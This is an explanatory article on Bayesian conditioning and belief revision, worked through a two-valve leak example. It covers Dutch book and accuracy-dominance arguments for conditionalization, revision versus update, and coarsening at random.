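# Conditioning on Evidence: Bayesian and Plausibility-Based Updating, and Their Limits with Finite Data

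## Possible worlds, observations and a running example

Conditioning is a rule for changing one's opinions in the light of evidence. It eliminates every possibility that the evidence contradicts and leaves the relative likelihood or ranking of the rest unchanged. For example, if rain tomorrow was twice as likely as snow, and we learn only that tomorrow will not be dry, rain is still twice as likely as snow. The best-known version is Bayesian updating, which applies the rule to probabilities. The rule also works on a ranking of possibilities from more to less plausible, without numbers. Rival rules for such rankings reorder the possibilities without eliminating any. Much of the literature on these rules is about which of them are rational. A more practical question is which of them lead to true beliefs, given that evidence arrives piecemeal, may be partly false, and is never complete.

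The probabilistic rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763. The theory of belief revision took its standard form in 1985, when Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls the AGM model, after their initials. Learning theory, the study of when a learner is bound to arrive at the right answer, stems from work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and above all E. Mark Gold in 1967. Belief revision and learning theory met only in the late 1990s, when the philosopher Kevin Kelly and others began to ask whether the rules for revising beliefs lead to true ones. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2014) then put the question in terms of possible worlds, and recent work such as *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini,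 Christoff and colleagues, 2025) still uses its definitions.

### Two valves

A tank has two valves, A and B, and water on the floor shows that at least one of them leaks. Seeing a valve drip proves that it leaks, but a leaky valve drips only now and then, so an hour without a drip doesn't rule out a leak.

A *possible world* is one complete way things might be, complete at least in everything that bears on the question. The agent (the usual word for whoever or whatever holds the beliefs) has three worlds left to consider:

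- world *a*: only A leaks;
- world *b*: only B leaks;
- world *c*: both leak.

A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which it is true. "A leaks" is the set {*a*, *c*}, and "B leaks" is {*b*, *c*}. Logical operations then become set operations. The conjunction of two propositions is the set of worlds they share, so "A leaks and B leaks" is {*c*}. The negation of a proposition is the set of worlds outside it. "B does not leak" is therefore {*a*}, since the agent has already excluded the case where neither valve leaks. One proposition implies another when the first is a subset of the second. Philosophers disagree about what worlds are. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, mentions one tradition that builds them out of sentences and another that takes them as basic. The mathematics of updating is the same either way.

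An *observation* is a proposition that the agent can receive as evidence. The two observations here are *p* = {*a*, *c*}, "A leaks", and *q* = {*b*, *c*}, "B leaks". "B does not leak" is a proposition but not an observation, because the agent never receives it as evidence, whether or not drips appear. Baltag and colleagues call a set of worlds together with a set of observations an *epistemic space*. Both sets may be infinite, but the theory requires them to be countable, meaning that one could number their members 1, 2, 3 and so on.

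Baccini and colleagues add the condition that no two worlds make exactly the same observations true, because an agent could never distinguish such a pair from data. The valve example meets this condition: *a* makes only *p* true, *b* makes only *q* true, and *c* makes both true. But every observation the agent could make in *a* or *b* is also possible in *c*. This overlap causes most of the trouble with the example, which is presumably why both papers use the same three-world structure, with different letters, to expose a weakness in one of the rules.

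Another assumption is that the true world is on the list. If both valves are sound and the water comes from a cracked pipe, none of the rules will lead to that conclusion, because they delete or reorder worlds but never add any.

### Ruled out, believed, more or less likely

The list of worlds represents what the agent has ruled out, but not which of the remaining worlds it favours. A *probability distribution* and a *plausibility order* both add this information. The probability distribution gives each world a number, here 0.5 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.2 for *c*. The plausibility order only ranks the worlds, here with *a* first, then *b*, then *c*.

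These define three attitudes the agent can have to a proposition. The agent *knows* it if it is true in every world on the list. The agent *believes* it if it is true in all the most plausible worlds, which here means in *a*. The agent's *confidence* in it is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true.

| Proposition | Worlds | Known? | Believed? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
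| At least one valve leaks | *a*, *b*, *c* | yes | yes | 1 |
| Exactly one valve leaks | *a*, *b* | no | yes | 0.8 |
| A leaks (*p*) | *a*, *c* | no | yes | 0.7 |
| B does not leak | *a* | no | yes | 0.5 |
| B leaks (*q*) | *b*, *c* | no | no; believes the opposite | 0.5 |
| Both leak | *c* | no | no; believes the opposite | 0.2 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, "B leaks" and "B does not leak" have the same probability, yet the agent believes one and rejects the other. This is consistent because the order compares single worlds, while the probability of *q* adds up two of them. Belief in this sense is therefore not just a rounded-off probability. Huber contrasts the three verdicts that belief revision theory allows on a proposition (belief, disbelief and suspended judgment) with the Bayesian's whole scale of probabilities. Suspended judgment comes from ties. If *a* and *b* tied for first place,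 the agent would have no view on whether A leaks but would still believe that exactly one valve does.

Knowledge also differs from belief in that nothing learned later can defeat it, whereas belief rests on assumptions that may have to be given up, as Friedman and Halpern describe in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. Their example is an engineer who tests an electrical circuit with possibly faulty parts by setting the inputs and reading the outputs. Even if every test so far fits a circuit with no faults, the engineer may strongly believe that there are none but does not know it, since a fault might show only in an untested combination of inputs. Similarly, as long as nobody has seen valve B drip, an observer may believe that it doesn't leak but does not know it.

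### Data streams

The agent receives evidence one observation at a time. A *data stream* is an endless sequence of observations, such as *p*, *p*, *q*, *p*, and so on. At any stage the agent has seen only a finite beginning of it. Treating the stream as endless lets us ask what would happen if the inquiry never stopped.

A stream is *sound* for a world if every observation in it is true in that world, and *complete* for a world if every observation true in that world eventually appears in it. Baltag and colleagues assume both conditions for most of their results. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) describes streams that meet both as the most accommodating conditions for learning, which is fair because such streams contain no errors and omit no true observation.

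In the valve example, world *a* has exactly one sound and complete stream, *p* repeated forever, and world *b* has only *q* repeated forever. World *c* has infinitely many, because any infinite sequence of *p*'s and *q*'s in which each occurs at least once is sound and complete. Completeness does not limit how late the first *q* can appear. A stream for *c* may begin with a million *p*'s, and until the first *q* the agent's data are the same as they would be in world *a*.

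The idea comes from Gold, who studied how a learner could work out a language's grammar. In his abstract, as reproduced by the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a *text* lists the strings of the language in any order, each at least once, while an *informant* also tells the learner which strings do not belong. The valve agent has a text. With an informant, it would also be told "B does not leak" whenever that was true, which would make it much easier to tell *a* from *c*.

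Some learning theorists instead treat a hypothesis as a claim about the stream itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* takes "all observed emeralds are green" to be true of just one stream, the one in which every item is green. Whether a hypothesis is true can then depend on the order of the data, unlike in the valve example, where *p* followed by *q* points to the same world as *q* followed by *p*.

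In practice, a week of drips at A and none at B is evidence about B. The framework leaves this evidence out by assuming that an agent who observes *p* learns only that A leaks, and nothing about how it came to see this or what it failed to see meanwhile. Friedman and Halpern call this a strong assumption. Their example is a trekker in Nepal who, by seeing that it is raining in Boston, also learns something about cable television in Nepal. For the valves, the assumption means that the agent has no idea how often a leaky valve drips, which is a bit artificial but keeps the example simple.

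### Why one step is not enough

The original AGM theory treats an update rule roughly as a single step that takes old beliefs and an observation and returns new beliefs. This approach fails at the second observation.

Huber illustrates this with an example about the weather. Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that forecasts are always reliable. She also ranks these beliefs by how firmly she holds them, with the sunny Wednesday at the bottom. On Monday she learns that the forecast is rain for both days, so she uses the ranking and gives up her belief in a sunny Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable, and she needs a ranking to choose between the two. She no longer has a usable one, because AGM revision takes beliefs and a ranking as input but returns only beliefs. The remedy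 is what Gärdenfors and Hans Rott called the principle of categorical matching, which says that the agent's state must be represented in the same form before and after a revision.

The valve example shows that an agent's old beliefs and the new evidence do not determine its new beliefs. Suppose one agent ranks the worlds *a*, *b*, *c* from most to least plausible, and another ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. Both believe exactly what is true in *a*. When they observe *q*, "B leaks", they must rule out *a*. The first agent then moves to *b* and concludes that A is sound, while the second moves to *c* and concludes that both valves leak.

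So the rule has to act on the whole state, order or probabilities included, and return a state of the same kind. Once it does, a rule for one step fixes a rule for every finite sequence. Write $M$ for the starting state, $R_1$ for the one-step rule, $\varepsilon$ for the empty sequence and $\sigma * o$ for the sequence $\sigma$ followed by one more observation $o$. Then

$$R(M, \varepsilon) = M, \qquad R(M, \sigma * o) = R_1(R(M, \sigma), o).$$

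An agent with no data leaves its initial state unchanged, then applies the one-step rule to its current state after each new observation. It can forget its past observations as long as it keeps its current state. Conditioning a probability distribution fits this pattern without modification because the result is again a probability distribution.

A second reason to look at whole sequences is that a single step can hide the difference between rules. Suppose the valve agent observes *q* and then *p*. After *q*, conditioning (deleting *a*), minimal revision (moving only *b* to the top) and lexicographic revision (moving *b* and *c* together above *a*) all lead to the belief that only B leaks. After *p*, conditioning and lexicographic revision lead to the belief that both valves leak, but minimal revision returns the agent to the belief that only A leaks, even though the agent has already seen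 B drip.

### A leak that comes to light and a leak that starts

Throughout all this the valves themselves stay as they are, and only the agent's information about them grows. Keeping track of a world that changes is a different task. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon drew the line in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter of Gärdenfors's volume *Belief Revision*. They call it *revision* when an agent gets new information about a static world, and *update* when it brings its beliefs up to date because the world has changed. (The word is unlucky, since "Bayesian updating" is on the revision side of the line.)

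*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which belief update and belief revision lead to different conclusions. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, each with a motion-activated light, and believes that either both lights are on or both are off. In one scenario, nobody has entered either room, and a camera shows that the light in room B is on. The agent should conclude that both lights are on. In the other scenario, the agent watches a robot enter room B, so the light there must now be on. This gives the agent no information about room A, so the agent should conclude that either both lights are on or only the light in room B is.

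The same thing happens with the valves. The agent believes that only A leaks. If it learns that B has been leaking all along, the most plausible world left is *b*, and it stops believing that A leaks, because B's leak explains the water on the floor. If it learns instead that somebody has just knocked valve B and broken the seal, the sensible conclusion is that both valves now leak, because breaking B's seal does not stop A's leak.

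Researchers disagree about how much revision and updating differ. Bonanno cites a 1996 result by Pavlos Peppas and colleagues that, for a fixed set of initial beliefs, revising is "much the same as updating", and reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Friedman and Halpern think the distinction between static and dynamic worlds is itself somewhat misleading, because revision requires only that the *propositions* keep their truth values. Moving a block can make "the block is on the table" false, but not "the block is on the table at time 0". They show that if every proposition is dated, update satisfies every requirement of AGM revision except that the initial order must rank every pair of worlds. Bayesian updating, they point out, similarly assumes that its propositions keep their truth values. So "A leaks" is best read as "A was leaky when the inspection began", which a repair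 on the third day would not make false.

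## Conditioning a probability

Suppose the agent calls a plumber instead of waiting for drips. The plumber will take valve A apart today and valve B tomorrow, and will correctly report each time whether the valve leaks. As before, the agent gives probability 0.5 to *a* (only A leaks), 0.3 to *b* (only B leaks) and 0.2 to *c* (both leak). Today's report is *p*, "A leaks".

The *conditional probability* of a hypothesis $H$ given evidence $E$ is the share of $E$'s probability that lies in worlds where $H$ is true too:

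$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}, \qquad \text{provided } P(E) > 0.$$

This is the ratio formula. The agent can work it out before any evidence comes in, since it only describes how the agent's present probabilities hang together. Conditioning adds a rule about time. When the agent learns $E$ and nothing more, the new probability of $H$ should be the old probability of $H$ given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E).$$

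### Deletion and rescaling

To apply the rule to single worlds, the agent sets the probability of every world outside $E$ to 0, then divides the remaining probabilities by $P(E)$ so that they add up to 1 again. After learning *p*, the agent sets the probability of world *b* to 0. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.7, so the agent divides each by 0.7. If tomorrow's report is *q*, "B leaks", the agent sets the probability of *a* to 0 too.

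| World | At the start | *b* deleted | Rescaled: after *p* | After *q* as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0 |
| *b*: only B leaks | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*: both leak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.286 | 1 |

Bayes' theorem follows in one line. The ratio formula, applied once in each direction, gives two expressions for the probability of the overlap, $P(H \mid E)\,P(E) = P(H \cap E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H)$, and dividing by $P(E)$ yields

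$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The factor $P(E \mid H)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the example, let the hypothesis be "B leaks" and the evidence be *p*. The agent assigns 0.5 to "B leaks", and 0.2 of that lies in a world where A leaks too. The likelihood is therefore 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the theorem gives "B leaks" a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.286 given *p*.

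Dividing the theorem for $H$ by the theorem for its negation gets rid of $P(E)$, which is often the hardest of these numbers to come by. What remains is the odds form:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

The odds on "B leaks" start at 1 to 1. If B leaks, *p* has probability 0.4, and if B does not leak, *p* is certain, because something must account for the water. The new odds are therefore 0.4 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.286. Learning that A leaks makes a leak at B less likely, though it doesn't rule one out, because A's leak already explains the puddle.

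### Ratios, order and zeros

Conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two surviving worlds, because rescaling divides both by the same number. World *a* was two and a half times as probable as *c* before the plumber came, and it still is after conditioning on *p*. Conditioning also preserves the ratio between any two propositions that imply the evidence, but not between propositions in general. For example, the ratio of "B leaks" to "B does not leak" went from 1:1 to 2:5, because *p* ruled out some of the worlds where B leaks and none of those where it does not.

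Conditioning is also the only rule that gives the evidence probability 1 and preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the worlds where the evidence is true. Such a rule must multiply all of those probabilities by the same constant, and only $1/P(E)$ makes them sum to 1. Any other rule either leaves some probability on worlds that the evidence excludes or changes the ratios among worlds where the evidence is true.

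The order of the evidence makes no difference to the final result. If *w* is a world where both $E$ and $F$ are true, then conditioning on $E$ and afterwards on $F$ gives

$$\frac{P(w)/P(E)}{P(E \cap F)/P(E)} = \frac{P(w)}{P(E \cap F)},$$

and swapping $E$ and $F$ leaves the right-hand side as it was. Had the plumber opened valve B first, the agent would have passed through different opinions (0.6 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*) and still ended with certainty that both valves leak. Hearing the same report twice has no more effect than hearing it once.

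A world with probability 0 stays at 0, since dividing 0 by a positive number gives 0. If the plumber reports *p* and later says that A is sound after all, the agent would have to condition on {*b*}, and the ratio formula would give 0 divided by 0. The agent therefore has to treat reports that may be wrong as clues rather than facts. The same problem can come from the starting probabilities, since an agent that gave *c* probability 0 at the outset would have no defined response to *p* followed by *q*.

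### One bet at two prices

None of this shows that anyone *ought* to condition. An agent could accept the ratio formula today, adopt quite different probabilities tomorrow, and obey the laws of probability on both days. The best-known argument for conditioning uses bets. Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, recalls thinking in 1972 that the argument was well known, failing to find it in print, and reconstructing it for a course handout. Teller (1973) then published it in *Conditionalization and observation*, with full credit to Lewis.

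A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but that together lose money whatever happens. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent that gives a proposition probability $x$ regards $x$ times £$S$ as the fair price of a bet that pays £$S$ if the proposition is true, and will buy or sell at that price.
2. The agent knows that exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions will come in as evidence, and has a plan that fixes its new probabilities for each.
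3. When the evidence comes in, the agent follows the plan and bets accordingly.
4. Opinions and plans that commit an agent to a sure loss are irrational.

Suppose the agent plans to give *a* probability 0.6 after *p*, where conditioning would give 0.714. A bookmaker who knows the plan, but knows no more about the valves than the agent does, proposes three trades. Today the agent buys, for £35, a bet that pays £70 if only A leaks, and sells, for £29.40, a bet that pays £42 if A leaks. If the plumber reports *p*, the agent will sell the first bet back for £42. Each price is fair according to the agent's probabilities at the time of the trade (0.5 × 70, 0.7 × 42 and 0.6 × 70).

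| True world | Bet bought today | Bet sold today | Bet sold after *p* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | +£35.00 | −£12.60 | −£28.00 | −£5.60 |
| *b*: only B leaks | −£35.00 | +£29.40 | no trade | −£5.60 |
| *c*: both leak | −£35.00 | −£12.60 | +£42.00 | −£5.60 |

If the planned probability is $r$ instead of 0.6, and the second bet's payout changes to match, the sure loss is £70 × ($P(a) - r\,P(p)$). This is zero only if $r = P(a)/P(p)$, the conditional probability. If $r$ is too high, the bookmaker can still guarantee a loss by taking the other side of every trade.

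Lewis explains the trick with a *conditional bet*, which is void unless its condition is met. One example is a £70 bet on *a* that is void unless A leaks. The agent can build this bet from two ordinary bets at today's prices for £50. The agent can also wait for *p* and then bet on *a*, which costs £42 under the plan. The agent therefore puts two prices on the same bet, and the bookmaker gains the difference.

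The bookmaker must know the plan beforehand, because the direction of today's trades depends on it. An agent that moves to 0.6 tomorrow without having planned to gives nobody a chance to exploit it. Some indefinite plans can't be exploited either. Suppose the agent plans to move to either 0.6 or 0.8 after *p* but leaves open which. Its present conditional probability, 0.714, is an average of the two, with weights 3/7 and 4/7. An agent that gave the two outcomes those chances would expect to break even on each bet, and bets that break even on average can't lose in every case. This requires 0.714 to lie between the values that the plan allows. If the agent plans to move to either 0.5 or 0.6, the three trades above still cost it at least £5.60 in every world. The Dutch book is therefore an argument against definite plans that depart from conditioning, and against indefinite ones unless the conditional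 probability is an average of the values they allow.

Williamson (2011), in *Objective bayesianism, bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, rejects the argument outright, arguing that in certain circumstances a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent however the agent changes its degrees of belief. If that is right, exposure to a sure loss over time doesn't by itself show that a rule is bad, since every rule is exposed to one in those circumstances. Premise 4 would then need a restriction, and that restriction would need its own defence.

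Peter M. Brown's 1976 argument about practical stakes needs no bookmaker. He asked which updating plan an agent should expect to guide its later choices best. Suppose that after the agent learns *p*, someone offers it insurance for £30 that pays £100 if B leaks too. The agent would buy the insurance if it had planned to assign *c* a probability of 0.4, though by its present probabilities the insurance is worth only £28.60 given *p*. Brown proved that planning to condition never does worse in expectation than a rival plan, and that for every rival there are some choices where it does strictly better.

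### Expected accuracy

Someone who never bets might shrug at all this. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, keep Brown's structure but count closeness to the truth where Brown counted practical gains. Their argument, as Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, set it out, runs as follows:

1. A *strictly proper* measure gives the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities in each world. Strictly proper means that every probability distribution expects itself to be less inaccurate than any alternative.
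2. The possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*: exactly one of them is true, and the agent will learn which.
3. A plan assigns a probability distribution to each possible piece of evidence, and its inaccuracy in a world is that of the distribution it would lead to there.
4. The agent should choose the plan with the lowest inaccuracy on average, weighted by its present probabilities.

The usual example of a strictly proper measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the agent's probabilities and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). If it added up the absolute gaps instead, an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 would expect to do best by reporting a probability of 1.

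For the valves it is enough to score the probabilities of the three worlds. Let $x$ be the probability that the plan gives to *a* after *p*, with the remaining $1-x$ going to *c*. The plan's Brier score is $2(1-x)^2$ if *a* is the true world and $2x^2$ if *c* is. If *b* is true, the plumber finds A sound, the agent becomes certain of *b*, and the score is 0. The agent's present expectation is therefore

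$$0.5 \times 2(1-x)^2 + 0.2 \times 2x^2 = (1-x)^2 + 0.4x^2.$$

At $x = 0.6$ this is 0.304. Its minimum is 0.286, at $x = 5/7 \approx 0.714$, which is the value that conditioning gives.

The general proof uses the same idea. A plan's expected inaccuracy is a sum with one term for each possible piece of evidence, and the agent can minimise each term separately. In the term for $E$, the agent's present probabilities are proportional to the conditional ones, so the best distribution to adopt on learning $E$ is the one with the lowest expected inaccuracy under $P(\cdot \mid E)$. By strict propriety, that is $P(\cdot \mid E)$ itself.

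Pettigrew and Briggs object that the fourth premise gives the agent's present probabilities a special authority, and that it makes departures from conditioning only unwise, not inconsistent. (A lottery ticket is a poor bet, but buying one involves no contradiction, and some people win.) Many decision theorists also reject maximising expected value as a general norm, because it forbids some kinds of risk aversion that seem reasonable. Almost nobody rejects *dominance*, the principle that one shouldn't pick an option when another is better in every possible world.

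So they score the starting probabilities and the plan together, as a pair, and add the two inaccuracies. They prove that for every pair in which the plan departs from conditioning, some other pair, with a plan that does condition, is less inaccurate in every world. For the agent that starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and plans on 0.6 after *p*, one such pair starts at 0.46, 0.29 and 0.25 and conditions, which takes *a* to 0.648:

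| True world | Original start and plan | Alternative start, with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | 0.700 | 0.686 |
| *b*: only B leaks | 0.780 | 0.778 |
| *c*: both leak | 1.700 | 1.698 |

The margins are small, but they exist in all three worlds, so even an agent that knows nothing about the valves can tell that it could have done better. The argument is only against combining these starting probabilities with this plan. Starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be fine with a different plan, and assigning 0.6 after *p* would be fine with different starting probabilities.

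When Pettigrew and Briggs first published the theorem, they also claimed, mistakenly, that probabilistic opinions paired with a conditioning plan are never even weakly dominated, meaning that no alternative is sometimes better and never worse. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gives a counterexample that uses evidence of probability 0. In it, an agent gives *b* probability 0 and plans to become certain of *a* on hearing that A is sound. The plan is absurd, but it counts as conditioning because the definition doesn't constrain responses to evidence with probability 0. A plan to become certain of *b* instead does better if *b* is true and equally well otherwise.

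Without that clause the original argument fails, since a pair that beats the non-conditioning one might itself be dominated. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring a plan to give probability 1 to whatever evidence comes in. Plans that condition and meet this requirement are not even weakly dominated, so the original conclusion holds.

Both accuracy arguments also assume that accuracy is the only thing that makes probabilities good from the standpoint of knowledge. Peter Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) argue against this assumption in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. They grant that it has been fruitful but don't think its fruitfulness justifies it.

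### Whether the plan still binds tomorrow

These arguments assess a plan made today. Suppose the agent plans to condition, hears *p*, and then thinks again. The valves came from the same batch, so a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely than the agent had assumed, and it settles on a probability of 0.6 for *a* instead of 0.714. Is it irrational to depart from the plan?

Sarah Paul's principle of diachronic continence is that it is irrational to abandon a plan if nothing has happened that one didn't allow for when making it. This principle is one way to get from having a plan to being required to carry it out. Pettigrew and Briggs regard it as a controversial addition and offer an example against it. Someone buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind in the afternoon, and sells them to a friend at a small loss. Never buying the tickets would have been better in every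 possible case, but each decision was sensible when it was made, and people are allowed to change their minds. By the same reasoning, Pettigrew and Briggs conclude that their argument doesn't show that an agent with given starting probabilities must move to the conditional ones, though they think it does show that the earlier and later probabilities should fit each other. To a sceptic who asks why anyone should be consistent over time, they reply that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime than less. They admit that they aren't sure how to settle the matter if the sceptic cares only about accuracy at each moment.

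Another approach does without the plan. After learning $E$, the agent compares the distributions it might adopt, weighting worlds by its old probabilities but counting only those where $E$ is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that conditioning does best on this comparison. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument of this type, which its author first proposed with Hannes Leitgeb, later gave up and now accepts again. Pettigrew and Briggs raise the worry that the old probabilities don't take account of $E$, which the argument answers by using $E$ to decide which worlds count. But it still gives those worlds their old weights, which the agent with the two valves from one batch no longer trusts. The argument seems sufficient for an agent that has found no fault in its earlier opinions, but the case for conditioning the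 old probabilities is weak if the agent has found one. It should then presumably correct its starting probabilities and condition those on *p*.

### Knowing what one has learned

The plumber's visit fits the partition premise because the agent has arranged it so that today's report will be "A leaks" or "A does not leak", exactly one of these is true, and the agent will hear which. Reading a digital scale or asking a reliable expert a yes-or-no question also fits. Waiting for drips does not, because *p* and *q* are both true in world *c* and the agent may see only one of them. Simple conditioning can then go wrong. Nielsen assumes a partition for the sake of the proofs but concedes that the assumption is "not really philosophically defensible" as a general claim about evidence.

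Besides the partition, Greaves and Wallace need the agent to be certain that whatever it learns is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the two conditions together are equivalent to requiring that, for every proposition that might be the whole of its evidence, the agent is certain in advance that it will learn the proposition if and only if the proposition is true.

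Ordinary learning seldom fits this premise. Somebody about to switch on a radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could also be raining there without the radio mentioning it. Redescribing the evidence as "the radio is reporting rain in Singapore" doesn't help, because the radio might be reporting it while the listener hears only static. Redescribing it in terms of the listener's own experience doesn't help either, because a voice may have a British accent, or pause before the word "Singapore", without the listener noticing. This defense would work only if people learned solely about their own experience and never missed anything in it. Small children learn plenty about the world, yet they may not even have the concept of an experience.

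Schoenfield then shows that, when the conditions fail, the plan that minimises expected inaccuracy is to condition on the proposition *that one has learned E*, rather than on $E$ itself. When the conditions hold, the agent regards the two propositions as equivalent, so the two rules agree. On this account, conditioning is still the right way to change probabilities, but people condition on the wrong proposition. The corrected version requires anyone who learns something to become certain of having learned it. Many philosophers dislike this consequence, and those who think that people can know things without being in a position to know that they know them will be reluctant to accept it.

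Insisting that rational agents always meet the two conditions doesn't help such critics, because an agent that meets the conditions treats "$E$" and "I have learned $E$" as equivalent. Ordinary conditioning on $E$ therefore makes it certain of both.

Aaron Bronfman proposed considering only plans that the agent can competently carry out. Someone who sometimes learns something without realising it can't carry out a plan that depends on realising it. Schoenfield replies that agents may be wrong about their own abilities. Suppose a parent reasonably expects to be unable to doubt that their child is the best player on the team, but is in fact able to judge the evidence. If only the plans the parent expects to be able to follow are considered, the parent has to be certain of the child's superiority whatever the evidence shows. In any case, the rule resulting from Bronfman's restriction would vary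 from agent to agent and would not be ordinary conditioning.

The remaining option is to deny that the rational way to update is the one that maximises expected accuracy. Schoenfield thinks this is the most promising option for those who reject the consequence. It avoids the unwelcome certainty, but it also removes a premise of Greaves and Wallace's argument for ordinary conditioning.

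## Evidence that does not fit the simple rule

Plain conditioning suits the plumber's visit because the agent becomes certain of each report, had given it a positive probability, and learns only that it is true. Much evidence does not meet all three conditions, and the third is the easiest to overlook.

### Choosing what to report

Suppose a neighbour has looked at both valves and offers to name one that leaks, tossing a coin to choose if both do. The neighbour says "A leaks". Plain conditioning gives *a* a probability of 0.714, just as it did for the plumber. But the neighbour was certain to say "A leaks" in world *a* and had a probability of 0.5 of saying it in *c*. The agent should therefore compare 0.5 for *a* with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for *c*, which gives *a* a probability of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833.

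Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such tanks, about 500 leak only at A, 300 only at B, and 200 at both. The neighbour says "A leaks" for about 600 of them, and 500 of those leak only at A.

Plain conditioning also raises the probability that both valves leak from 0.2 to 0.286 if the neighbour names A, and to 0.4 if the neighbour names B. Oddly, the agent would know in advance that the probability would rise, whatever it heard. Once the agent allows for the coin, the probability falls to 0.167 after "A leaks" and rises to 0.25 after "B leaks". Weighted by the probability of each report, these average 0.2.

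Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the mistake to the list of possibilities. The list of worlds leaves out what the neighbour would say in each of them. A longer list includes it:

| World | The neighbour says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | "A leaks" | 0.5 |
| *b* | "B leaks" | 0.3 |
| *c* | "A leaks" | 0.1 |
| *c* | "B leaks" | 0.1 |

Ordinary conditioning applied to this list deletes the second and fourth rows and gives the correct 0.833. This again follows Schoenfield's advice to condition on having learned *E* rather than on *E* itself.

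The longer list is often a nuisance to draw up, so it helps to know when the agent can do without it. Statisticians call the condition *coarsening at random*. (The report is a coarse description of the world, since it leaves some of the detail out.) Plain conditioning on $E$ is right exactly when the chance of receiving the report is the same in every world where it is true:

$$P(\text{report } E \mid w) = P(\text{report } E \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \text{ in } E \text{ with positive probability}.$$

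This follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the probability of each world by the chance of the report in that world. If that chance is the same in every world in $E$, it cancels when the agent rescales the probabilities.

The condition always holds if no two possible reports can be true together (the partition premise). It may fail when reports overlap. Grünwald and Halpern show that with exactly two overlapping reports, each of which has some chance of being made, it can't hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the valve example, the neighbour always says "A leaks" in *a*, so for the condition to hold for that report, the neighbour must also always say it in *c*. Then 0.714 is correct after "A leaks". But the neighbour now says "B leaks" only in *b*, so that report should make the agent certain of *b*, while plain conditioning gives *b* a probability of only 0.6.

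Overlap causes no error if the test is chosen at random before anyone has looked. If the plumber tosses a coin to decide which valve to open and then reports whether it leaks, the report "A leaks" has a probability of one half in both *a* and *c*, and 0.714 is correct. If the same report comes from the neighbour, who looked first and then chose what to say, the correct figure is 0.833. Grünwald and Halpern prove that a procedure like the plumber's can generate every case where the condition holds, if the experimenter may also discard some results and pick again, with the same probability of a discard in every world.

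Drips are more like the neighbour example. If all leaky valves drip at the same rate, the first drip always comes from A in world *a*, but only half the time in world *c*.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Plain conditioning on "not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, but it ignores how the host chose which door to open. The host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. Assuming that the host chooses at random in the second case, the probability that the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3, compared with 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for door 1. Door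 2 therefore has the car with probability 2/3. "Car behind door 1" corresponds to "both valves leak" because each is the case where the speaker has a choice.

Often the agent doesn't know how the speaker chooses what to report. If the agent doesn't know which valve the neighbour names when both leak, the probability of *a* after "A leaks" could be anything from 0.714 (the neighbour always names A) to 1 (the neighbour always names B). Plain conditioning gives 0.714, the lowest of these values. The agent can instead assign probabilities to the neighbour's possible habits, and for a single report only the average chance of hearing "A leaks" in *c* then matters. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for an agent that can't assign those probabilities.

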